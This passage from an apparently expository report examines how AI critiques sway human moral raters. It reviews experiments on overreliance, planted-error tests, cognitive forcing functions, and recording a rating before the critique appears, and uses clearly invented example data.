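Even when people can't agree on a rating, they can often agree that a critique contains a mistake. Saunders and colleagues hid flaws in summaries to see whether raters would find them. Researchers can plant mistakes in critiques in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using planted errors to study how people respond to fluent AI text.

Each rater would get one version of the critique of the affair answer at random. One group would read the sound critique about the friend's interest in knowing. Another would read a critique with the same length, tone and suggested rating of 3, but with a false claim that the chatbot told the user to lie if her friend asked. Anyone can check that claim against the answer. A third group might read a critique with a logical fault, such as "The answer protects the couple's privacy. Affairs depend on privacy, so the answer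 approves of affairs."

Logical faults are useful for measuring overreliance because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that it doesn't follow from the argument. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. People don't always need training to react to such faults. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that AI explanations supporting false news headlines were less convincing when the explanations were logically invalid. These studies measured reasoning and factual belief, so neither shows how far a faulty critique would shift a moral rating.

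In a 2012 psychology experiment, people read either a strong or a weak argument defending consensual sex between adult siblings. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had extra time to reflect. This suggests that an interface might help raters distinguish good moral arguments from bad ones by slowing them down. But the evidence is thin. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate findings from the 2012 paper. At least one of them concerned a different experiment, in which prompting people to reflect had changed their answers to dilemmas.

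Now suppose a company tries three interfaces with sound and flawed critiques and gets these invented results:

| Interface | Points moved after sound critiques | Points moved after flawed critiques | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Design B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Design C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With design A, raters follow flawed critiques almost as readily as sound ones. Design B keeps three quarters of the useful movement and removes four fifths of the harmful movement. Design C halves both, so its raters are no better than A's at telling the critiques apart, and they now underrely on sound ones. A company that measured only flawed critiques would miss this and might call C a success because harmful movement fell from 1.0 to 0.5.

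Whether B is the best choice also depends on how often critiques are flawed. A rough calculation counts each point moved after a sound critique as a gain and each point moved after a flawed one as an equal loss. If half of all critiques are sound, A gains 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.1 points per item, while B gains 0.35. If 90% are sound, A gains 0.98 and B gains 0.79. A and B break even when about 73% are sound. But a company may want to give more weight to movement after flawed critiques, because errors don't average out when raters see the same critique.

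By the same calculation, C is never the best option, because it always gains or loses half as much as A. The company should prefer A to C when A does more good than harm, and show no critique when A does more harm than good.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this kind of trade-off using Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Explanations containing examples made people more likely to accept correct advice than explanations listing the features behind the AI's answer. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

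An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on AI appropriately by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But explanations also made people follow the AI more, and the increase did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, following it more often raises the overall score.

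Comparing two designs this way takes many ratings. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points and each of the four combinations of design and critique has 100 independent ratings, the standard error of the comparison is 0.4. The real difference between A and B is 0.5 (0.7 − 0.2), so the test could easily miss it. With 400 ratings per combination, the standard error falls to 0.2.

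Planted faults have limits. A flawed critique can still push the rating in the right direction, for example if the chatbot's answer was too quick to recommend silence. If raters change their ratings after a flawed critique, this shows that they followed bad reasons, but not that their final ratings were worse. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting faults both in critiques that support higher ratings and in critiques that support lower ones. A bigger limitation is that planted faults must be clear enough for everyone to accept them as faults. A critique that gives the friend's interest too much weight, or leaves out that she once asked not to be told, contains no false sentence, and people may disagree about whether it is flawed. Ratings of critiques with planted faults should also stay out of the training data.

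### When a rater has learned something

A rater who changes his mind may simply have learned something, like the one who imagined the friend signing a mortgage. Discouraging that kind of change would defeat the purpose of showing critiques. It might also make reliance less appropriate, since Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) found a link between learning and appropriate reliance in a 100-person experiment, reported in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*.

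Switch rates, weight of advice and the coin-flip comparison can't distinguish raters who learned from a critique from those who deferred to it. Comparing how raters respond to sound and flawed critiques helps more. Raters can't learn anything about the chatbot's answer from a claim that misquotes it, so if their ratings move as far after false critiques as after sound ones, learning is unlikely to explain most of the movement.

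Researchers can also test whether the lesson carries over to a new item. In another invented case, a chatbot advises a user not to warn a colleague that he is about to lose his job, and the colleague's interest in knowing resembles the friend's. Researchers would show this item without a critique to raters who had earlier read the sound critique of the affair answer and to randomly chosen raters who hadn't, and ask both groups for a rating and a reason in their own words. If the raters who had seen the critique mention the colleague's interest more often, they took in its reasoning and weren't just copying its rating of 3.

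This still wouldn't prove that they had learned something true. Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots pushed people towards opposing moral theories, and both effects lasted at least two weeks. People can retain a lesson and apply it to new cases whether or not it is a good one. The strongest evidence of useful learning would be that raters apply a sound consideration to new items and change their ratings little after flawed critiques.

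### Why results from factual tasks may not carry over

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that AI explanations help people make better decisions only when they make the AI's answer easier to check. If an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A highlighted list of the factors behind an AI's prediction that someone will reoffend doesn't let a person check the prediction. Of the 29 results from earlier experiments that the paper lists, only five show people and AI together clearly doing better than either alone, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer.

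They connect this to an older distinction in psychology between intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and judgmental tasks, such as evaluative or aesthetic judgements, which don't. Moral rating is mostly a judgmental task. A participant in a fact-checking study, such as the Google DeepMind one discussed later, can compare a claim with a source. A moral rater can check whether the chatbot really told the user to lie, but has no document to consult on how much the friend's interest in knowing should count against the couple's privacy. An interface that works by getting people to check more carefully may not help much with that question.

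People in factual experiments may also learn how far to trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason showed participants the correct answer after every problem, so they could notice when the AI had misled them. Raters of moral questions usually get no such feedback. The lack of agreed answers also makes it hard to apply an alternative definition of appropriate reliance that Fok and Weld prefer, under which people should follow an AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. By this definition, someone who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. Applying the definition requires knowing those percentages, which nobody can calculate for moral ratings without an answer key.

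How well a result from a factual task carries over to moral rating depends on the kind of mistake in the critique. An interface that helps people catch false statements in a factual task has a good chance of helping them catch a critique that misdescribes the chatbot's answer. Its success in the factual task is much weaker evidence that it would protect them from a critique that is factually accurate but gives one consideration too much weight.

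## Cognitive forcing functions

Cognitive forcing functions, which make people think for themselves before they can accept AI input, come from medicine. Doctors who misdiagnose a patient often know enough to get it right, but a bias misleads them or they combine the findings badly. Training can warn doctors about these errors. Hospitals can also interrupt doctors as they make a diagnosis, for instance with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" to reconsider the case, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this approach to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, citing evidence that such interruptions improve diagnoses more than training does.

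A cognitive forcing function on a rating screen might be a half-minute wait before the critique appears, or a question about the critique that the rater must answer before the 1-to-9 scale unlocks.

### Habit or calculation

Buçinca and colleagues base their case for interruptions on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Judging every AI suggestion on its merits takes slow thinking, which people avoid by forming a general impression of how good the AI is and applying it to every suggestion. A rater who thinks the critic usually makes valid points may lower his 7 before he has thought about the friend. Interruptions are meant to break this habit.

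Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain, and go along with the AI when checking isn't worth it. On this account, a forcing function works by making it harder to go along.

They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. When people saw only this suggestion, they overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Drawing the AI's path on the maze made no clear difference at those two levels, but it reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, where following a line was far less work than solving the puzzle. Written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow,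 didn't reduce overreliance even in the hardest mazes. In another experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they overrelied less when the pay was higher.

Suppose a rater earns 30 cents per item and spends a minute on each, or $18 an hour. He loses money whenever he stops to weigh a critique. If he follows the critic to save time, he is likely to rely on it most when items are hard and to look for the quickest way through any forcing step. A higher rate per item wouldn't help, because it would also make speed more valuable. If he follows the critic out of habit, pay matters less. Even a conscientious rater on a good salary would drift into following it, and an interruption could help him without any change in pay. But an interruption on every item may become routine too.

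The bonus result favours the calculation account, though both may be partly true. It doesn't suggest a remedy for moral rating, however. The researchers could pay for correct mazes because they knew where the exit was, but nobody has an established correct rating for the affair answer. A company could pay raters for agreeing with one another, but if they have all read the same critique, the easiest way to agree is to follow it. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their account holds for judgements without a correct answer, such as whether a comment is toxic.

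### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Participants picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. For a quarter of the meals, the simulated AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

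The experiment had three forcing designs. In one, people made a decision alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they pressed a button. In the third, the message "AI is processing the image" appeared for 30 seconds before the suggestion did. Asking for a first answer also changes what a label records, and people who press a button for help may differ from those who don't. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In all five designs, the suggestion was explained with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Participants also made decisions about some meals without AI.

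The analysis covers 199 people. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The 49% comes from people who judged the same meals without seeing the AI's mistake. Wrong advice therefore lowered performance by 41 percentage points when it appeared immediately, and forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these meals than they would have alone.

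Forcing reduced overreliance but probably increased underreliance. People did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, so they must have made less use of its good suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues don't report results separately for meals where the AI was right, but their averages imply that people chose correctly on about 72% of them when the AI's suggestion appeared immediately and 67% with forcing.

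Results were weaker for the whole decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct decisions from 3% to 9%, but the share of people who followed the AI's full suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly. This is weak evidence that they work equally well, because only about 45 people used each design and each person saw just three wrong suggestions with it. The researchers excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a company can't assume that its least attentive raters would respond to forcing as the remaining participants did.

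### Who dislikes forcing and who benefits

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 against 2.64 on a 5-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's claim that people least liked the designs that helped them most rests largely on correlations. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust it less and like the system less. But anyone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less, so the correlations don't show that forcing made people like the system less.

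Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a high half and a low half. They conclude that forcing helped the high half more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the high half's fully correct decisions from 2% to 11%, while the low half's rose from 3% to 6%, a change that could be chance. But on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, the gains were almost the same (from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half). The paper reports no direct test of whether one half gained more than the other, so the evidence that forcing helped the high half more is weaker than its conclusion suggests.

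The dislike came mainly from people who enjoy thinking. With forcing functions, their average trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither rating fell among people who enjoy thinking less. Those who enjoy thinking may have felt they were already doing it and resented the obstacle.

De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, also says that differences in people's need for cognition mattered in more than one experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

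In moral rating, a difference like this would affect whose views a company collects. If raters who enjoy reflection resist a slanted critique and the rest follow it, the dataset will contain the first group's own opinions and a mix of human and AI opinion from everyone else.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people who are less inclined to think hard, and forcing only on the few decisions where it would make a large difference. A company can't easily predict which moral ratings those are. It could instead use forcing on a random tenth of items, which would annoy raters less than forcing on every item and let the company compare forced ratings with the rest.

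### Waiting and partial explanations

An enforced wait is the simplest forcing function, since the rater doesn't have to type anything. But it reduces the earnings of raters who are paid per item. If a rater normally completes 60 items an hour and earns $18, a 30-second wait on every item cuts his output to 40 items an hour and his pay to $12. The wait also doesn't ensure that he thinks about the item, and he may well look at his phone instead.

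In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje (2026) tested giving people advice later and more selectively in a face-matching task. This can reduce overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often, as they seem to have done in the meal experiment.

For moral items, it may matter whether the wait comes before or after the AI's critique. In the meal experiment, people waited before they saw the AI's suggestion, so they had time to form their own view. A wait after the critique would give raters time to weigh its argument, as in the 2012 experiment on sibling incest. Nobody seems to have compared the two for moral ratings.

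Another approach is to show people only part of the AI's reasoning, so that they have to work out the rest. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested such partial explanations in 2025. According to *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw complete solutions. This fits the calculation account, because a complete solution is easier to check, and leaving steps out makes people do more work without necessarily helping them find the mistake.

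A partial explanation of a critique might mention "the friend's interest in knowing" and leave the rater to work out why it matters. He might then think of her home and money himself, or of something better. But he couldn't check what the interface left out, and if the critique also rested on a false claim about the chatbot's answer, he might never see that claim.

### Questions about the AI's reasoning

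Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked people about the AI's reasoning, which none of the designs in the meal experiment did. Their experiment had 214 participants and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, participants saw an AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a forcing step, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the error.

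Some participants had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan, either from a list or in their own words. Others answered a "what if" question by picking the most critical step and considering what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button labelled "Proceed".

When the plan contained an error, people who had looked for assumptions overrelied least and people who had answered the "what if" question overrelied most, and only these two groups differed significantly. Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions question the most effective at reducing overreliance, but it didn't clearly reduce it more than the "Proceed" button did. When the plan was sound, the groups didn't differ reliably in how often they rejected it without good reason. Participants found the combination of both questions the most helpful, but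 it didn't reduce overreliance correspondingly.

The assumptions group has the highest accuracy in the paper's main text, but the lowest in an appendix that adjusts for differences between people and tasks (33%, against 52% for the "Proceed" group). The most likely explanation is that the appendix counts wrong answers as right ones, because it also reverses the main text's finding about which tasks people did best on. If so, the assumptions group was the most accurate in both analyses. The result is promising but uncertain until someone confirms this explanation.

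Separate interviews with 12 people suggest how the question might help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. Looking for assumptions led this person back to a specific step of the plan that seemed to rely on information the AI didn't have. A rater who vaguely senses that a critique is unfair could benefit in the same way.

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had an AI write questions that prompted people to reflect on its suggestions. Their 108 participants chose meals for someone managing diabetes. They made each choice alone, again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six aids, such as a written explanation, the AI's confidence level or reflective questions.

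Answering alone first, one of the forcing designs from the meal experiment, offered limited protection here. People abandoned a correct initial answer 46% of the time when the AI was wrong (94 of 203 cases) and corrected a wrong one 42% of the time when the AI was right (200 of 481). Both figures are for answers people gave before any of the six aids appeared.

The reflective questions didn't significantly improve accuracy. People also rated them lower than written explanations for ease and usefulness (3.9 against 5.4) and felt less trust and comfort with them. Chen and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the questions helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, reporting an improvement in one passage and a decline in another. Only 18 people used each aid, so the experiment provides weak evidence.

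One participant who saw the questions noticed that the AI had described pizza on a plate that had none, and became inclined to choose the other plate. It is harder to notice that a critique gives one consideration too much weight.

### Two forcing questions for the affair answer

Before the rater can enter a score for the affair answer, the screen might ask:

> What is one thing the critique assumes about the friend? Does anything in the user's message support it, and would your rating change if it were false?

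To answer sensibly, the rater has to compare the critique with the user's message. He may notice that the critique assumes the friend doesn't already know about the affair, which the user never said. If she knows and has chosen to keep it private, advice to stay quiet looks better, and he might settle on a 6. Or he may decide that she almost certainly doesn't know and give a 5. The question works in either case because he now has his own reason for the rating.

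The screen could instead ask:

> Have you considered the critique carefully? [Yes, continue]

A checkbox only adds a click, though it looks like a forcing function. The rater can tick it for every item without reading anything. It might interrupt the rater the first few times, but agreeing with the critic still takes almost no extra effort. It could even do harm, because the company would have a record of thousands of ticked boxes that looks like evidence of careful thought.

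The assumptions question should work better, but the evidence for that is indirect, given that Ghosh and colleagues found no clear advantage over their "Proceed" button. Raters can also get around it. "She might already know" would pass as an answer to many items about secrets, and a rater in a hurry could have a chatbot write something more convincing. A list of assumptions to choose from would save typing, but in Ghosh and colleagues' study an AI model wrote the lists. If a company's critic wrote them too, raters would be choosing from weak points that the critic itself had listed.

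The wording is also one-sided, because it directs the rater to look for gaps in the critique but not in the chatbot's answer. This may push him towards underreliance when the critique is sound. The chatbot also made an assumption, that an affair is the couple's own business. The screen could ask about both texts, which would mean more work for the rater, or ask each rater about one of them at random.

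### What may change with moral ratings

No published experiment seems to have tested a cognitive forcing function on moral ratings. The findings about plain factual mistakes are the most likely to carry over to moral rating, for example when a critique misquotes the chatbot.

Cognitive forcing may suit moral rating better than it suits nutrition apps in one respect. If it leads people to use more of their own judgement but doesn't make them more accurate, that is disappointing for a nutrition app. The same result could be useful to a company that collects moral ratings, provided that raters don't also ignore sound objections, because the company is paying for people's own judgement.

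Other differences make the outcome harder to predict. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a hard dilemma. If so, a question that keeps a rater thinking about a painful case for longer might make a suggested rating of 3 more tempting. The study of norm sensitivity described earlier also suggests that reflection may shift moral judgements by itself.

Extra thought also offers little protection when the rater has material from only one side. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study still moved towards the chatbot's view after five minutes of discussion. A forcing question about the critique's assumptions prompts the rater to look for what the critique left out, but he still has to think of it himself.

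## Recording a rating before the critique is shown

A forcing question may get a rater to think, but the company still has only one rating and can't tell whether it reflects the rater's own view or the critique's influence. If the rater scores the affair answer before seeing the critique, the company also has a rating that the critique can't have influenced. The meal experiment used this step as one of its forcing designs. For moral rating, having this initial score may matter more than any change in how carefully people think.

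### The procedure

For the affair answer, it would go like this:

1. The rater reads the user's question and the chatbot's answer, with no critique on the screen.
2. He gives a first rating of 7 and a confidence of 3 out of 5. He may also type a short reason, such as "tactful, and it's the couple's business".
3. The software locks the first rating.
4. The critique appears.
5. He gives a final rating of 5, again with his confidence and perhaps a reason.

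The lock is essential, because a first rating that the rater could edit after reading the critique would be no more independent of it than his final rating. If his reason for the first rating doesn't mention the friend's interest in knowing and his reason for the second does, he probably got the point from the critique.

A rater who knows that he can change his answer later may enter the first number carelessly. The company could discourage this by leaving out the critique on a random third of items without warning, so that any first rating might be final. Even a careful first rating can be influenced by critiques he read on earlier items, though not by the one he hasn't seen yet.

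The procedure comes from psychology experiments on advice, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, hears from an "advisor" and then decides. Rosbach and colleagues trace this setup to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers used it to study reliance on human advice long before they studied reliance on AI.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used a typical modern version in *More Isn't Always Better*. Their 348 participants read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They gave a prediction and a confidence rating, then read an AI's prediction with an explanation. Before they could predict again, they had to pick out the features the explanation had mentioned, which showed they had read it.

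### What changes when the AI comes second

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested when to show AI advice to 19 radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's opinion from the start, which gave a confidence percentage for each finding and a red triangle for those at 60% or higher. The other eight made all their diagnoses for an image before revealing the AI's opinion, and could then revise them.

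When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its opinion from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. The effect of the triangle is clearest just below and just above the 60% threshold, where the AI's confidence was almost the same. Radiologists who saw the AI's opinion from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who diagnosed first.

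Diagnosing first reduced agreement with the AI whether or not it was right. The fairest test uses findings on which radiologists rarely disagree, since the answer key there is most reliable:

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI visible from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

The radiologists who diagnosed first relied less on bad advice and slightly less on good advice. Across all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate (91% and 90%). Both groups took a little over three minutes per image on average, so asking for a first answer may not slow raters down much. With so few radiologists, all these differences are uncertain.

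One result suggests that order could matter more for moral items. The two groups reported 73% and 64% of the AI-flagged findings that radiologists tend to disagree about, but barely differed on the rest. The researchers chose this comparison only after seeing their main results, but it makes sense that advice has more influence on someone who sees it before settling a doubtful case.

When a question has a right answer, seeing the AI's answer first may do little harm to accuracy. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses both as a first and as a second opinion. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors did better with AI than without it, whether they used it throughout or only after making their own diagnosis.

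In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) used a task that sounds closer to moral rating. They asked people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. Some participants saw an AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. Others judged first. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy most when people saw them first, partly because a judgement entered before the assessment appears can't reflect it. But the experiment treated guilt as a factual question, and an earlier group had rated whether each statement suggested guilt or innocence.

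The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its estimate and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. They don't record their own judgement first, so no one can tell from the records how often they would have reached the same answer alone.

### An early rating can come too early

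Product ratings, like moral ratings, have no correct answers to check them against. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four Amazon products on 5-point scales. Participants first rated each product from its picture and description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews, rated the product again, read four actual reviews and rated it a third time. The other half saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers had rewritten the summaries so that each had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

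Everyone had therefore given a rating before seeing any AI text. Yet the summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points when it came straight after the description, compared with 0.4 points when they had first read the reviews it summarised. Both figures are derived from the paper's statistical model and average the positive and negative versions. A first rating based on a thin description gave people little protection against the summary's influence.

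On a moral rating screen, this is a reason to ask for the first rating only after the rater has read the whole item. If he scores the affair answer from its opening sentence, he commits to a rating with few reasons to support it. The comparison with critiques is imperfect, because a summary adds little after someone has read four reviews, whereas a critique may raise a consideration that the item doesn't mention.

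In the same model, a negative summary shown before the reviews also moved attitudes much more than a positive one did, by about 1.5 points compared with about 0.3. People who already liked a product had less room to move up, which may explain some of the difference. But most critiques point out faults, so they resemble the negative summaries.

A company can't rely on raters to report whether they were influenced. Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but the summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Comparing a rater's first and final ratings doesn't depend on the rater noticing the influence.

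### Holding on to the first rating

A rater who gives an answer a 7 before seeing a critique that scores it 3 can anchor on his own score instead of the critique's. This helps if the critique is flawed, but if it is sound, he may stay at 7 mainly because he has already chosen it.

The eight radiologists who made their diagnoses before seeing the AI's opinion revised only 70 of 10,560 afterward, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it.

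Much of this resistance was probably a mistake. Judged against the majority vote of other radiologists, the AI was right on about 94% of findings and these radiologists on about 90%, and their final answers still differed from the AI's on about 11%. A finding is either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. Given the 4-point gap in accuracy, the AI must have been right on about 7.5 of those 11 percentage points and the radiologists on about 3.5. The radiologists were therefore wrong in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

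Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished decision takes effort and that people dislike reversing themselves. Their screen added to the effort, because revising meant going back into a list of 33 findings. The radiologists who diagnosed first also found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion, and may have considered the matter closed.

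A rating screen could make it easier for raters to change their first rating by hiding it when asking for the final one, and by asking "How would you rate this answer now?" instead of "Do you want to change your rating?" Neither design seems to have been tested on moral ratings. Tamura and colleagues reminded participants of their first answer, which could have made some of them defend it instead of changing it.

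Confidence partly predicts who will keep their initial answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study, examined 206 cases in which 27 people initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a 5-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. At that rate, if people with a confidence of 2 switched half the time, those at 4 would switch about a quarter of the time.

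A company could use raters' confidence in their first ratings to find the ratings that a critique is likely to change, and collect more unassisted ratings on those items. But a confidence score of 4 may not mean the same thing for every rater. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, older adults were more confident in their first judgements than younger adults, yet changed them more on the switch dilemma.

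### Committing to a rating and moving anyway

A first rating doesn't reliably stop people from deferring. When a single AI was wrong, participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study who had just entered a correct prediction kept it 49% of the time for income, 73% for reoffending and 56% for dating.

Several AIs that agreed were harder to resist. Some participants saw advice from three AIs, which were sometimes unanimous and sometimes split two to one. The table shows how often people kept a correct first answer when all three AIs, or the majority of them, were wrong:

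| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

The researchers didn't control which cases the AIs agreed on. Profiles that misled all three AIs may also have confused people more, so unanimity may not account for the whole gap. Still, a company that shows critiques from several models shouldn't expect a first rating to protect much against overreliance when the critiques all make the same objection. Models can miss the same things, and a rater may take their agreement as independent confirmation.

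Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experts also moved a long way from their first estimates of tumour cells, on average about half of the distance to the AI's estimate (0.51 on the normalised measure described earlier). They distinguished better advice from worse to some extent. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and a still substantial 0.30 when it was further away. The AI reduced the experts' average error, but of 67 estimates that crossed an important clinical threshold to the same side as the AI's estimate, 38 went from right to wrong.

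Those weights probably exaggerate how well the experts could tell good advice from bad. The AI's figure was more likely to be the more accurate one when an expert's first estimate was unusually far off. A second attempt would then tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI's figure, even without advice. The experts had also made their first estimates two weeks earlier, so they weren't defending a number they had just entered.

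In the moral experiments, many people changed their ratings even though they had only just recorded them. Teng and colleagues' participants rated each scenario immediately before the chatbot began to argue about it. About a third of Tamura and colleagues' participants switched to the other side of the scale. People also changed their first judgements in consultancy experiments, in which one AI system argues for a single assigned answer.

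The radiologists changed their minds on 5% of disagreements, so how strongly people hold to a first answer clearly varies. They were experts doing familiar work, and the AI showed them only a triangle and a percentage. In Tamura and colleagues' study, people without special training faced a hard dilemma and read a five-part argument against their answer. Raters who see a written critique of a moral judgement are probably more like the people in that study. If so, rating first may reduce overreliance somewhat, but a company can't count on it to keep the final rating independent.

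### What an average hides

Suppose five people rate the affair answer, then read a critique that raises one point on each side and suggests a 6. These ratings are invented:

| Rater | First rating | Final rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| E | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Mean | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.85 | 0.49 | |

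Four of the five raters changed their ratings after seeing the critique, by an average of 1.5 points, even though comparing the two means would suggest that it had no effect. The spread of the ratings, measured by standard deviation, fell by almost three quarters. Two people had first rated the answer below the middle of the scale, on the "wrong" side, and afterward nobody did. If the company had saved only the final ratings, its records would show five people more or less agreeing that the advice was acceptable.

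In the radiology study, Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.55 among radiologists who saw the AI's opinion from the start, 0.49 among those who made a diagnosis before seeing it, and 0.44 among other radiologists who had labelled the images independently. The comparison involves different people and the differences are small, but they fit the idea that rating first preserves some disagreement even in the final answers.

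Raters can have a good reason to converge. If raters A and B had overlooked the user's statement that she had seen proof, and the critique pointed it out, they would have had good reason to change their ratings. The reasons they give might show whether this happened. A comparison group that rates twice without reading a critique in between would also help. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, average ratings barely changed after small talk, which suggests that rating twice doesn't shift the average much by itself. A company would also need to check that the spread of ratings stays steady.

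A fuller test would randomly assign raters to three groups. The first would rate twice without a critique, the second would rate before and after seeing the critique, and the third would see the critique before rating at all. Comparing the final ratings of the first two groups would show how the critique affected people who had already recorded a rating. Comparing those of the second and third would show the effect of rating first. No published experiment seems to have used this design with moral ratings and written critiques.

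### Which rating becomes the label

Using the first rating excludes the AI's influence and preserves disagreement, but it also discards whatever the critique helped people notice, which was the reason for having a critic. A company that always used first ratings could save money by not showing critiques, unless it wanted the final ratings for another purpose.

Using the final rating keeps those improvements, along with any deference to the critique. This makes sense if critiques are nearly always sound and mostly point out things anyone can check, such as the chatbot misreading the user's question, but it is a poor choice when they mainly argue that one value should count for more than another.

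Choosing whichever rating the rater was more confident in would favour the final rating for the wrong reason, because advice tends to make people more confident. The pathology experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when they had AI help, and confidence also rose in most of Tsuchiya and Baba's conditions. People can feel surer simply because their answer matches the AI's, even though they took that answer from the AI.

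Another rule would keep the first rating unless the rater gives a reason for changing it. If a rater moved from 7 to 5 without giving a reason, the rating would count as a 7. This would filter out some thoughtless changes, but it would also make changing a rating harder than keeping it, which could increase stubbornness. Asking all raters for a reason, including those who stay at 7, would be fairer.

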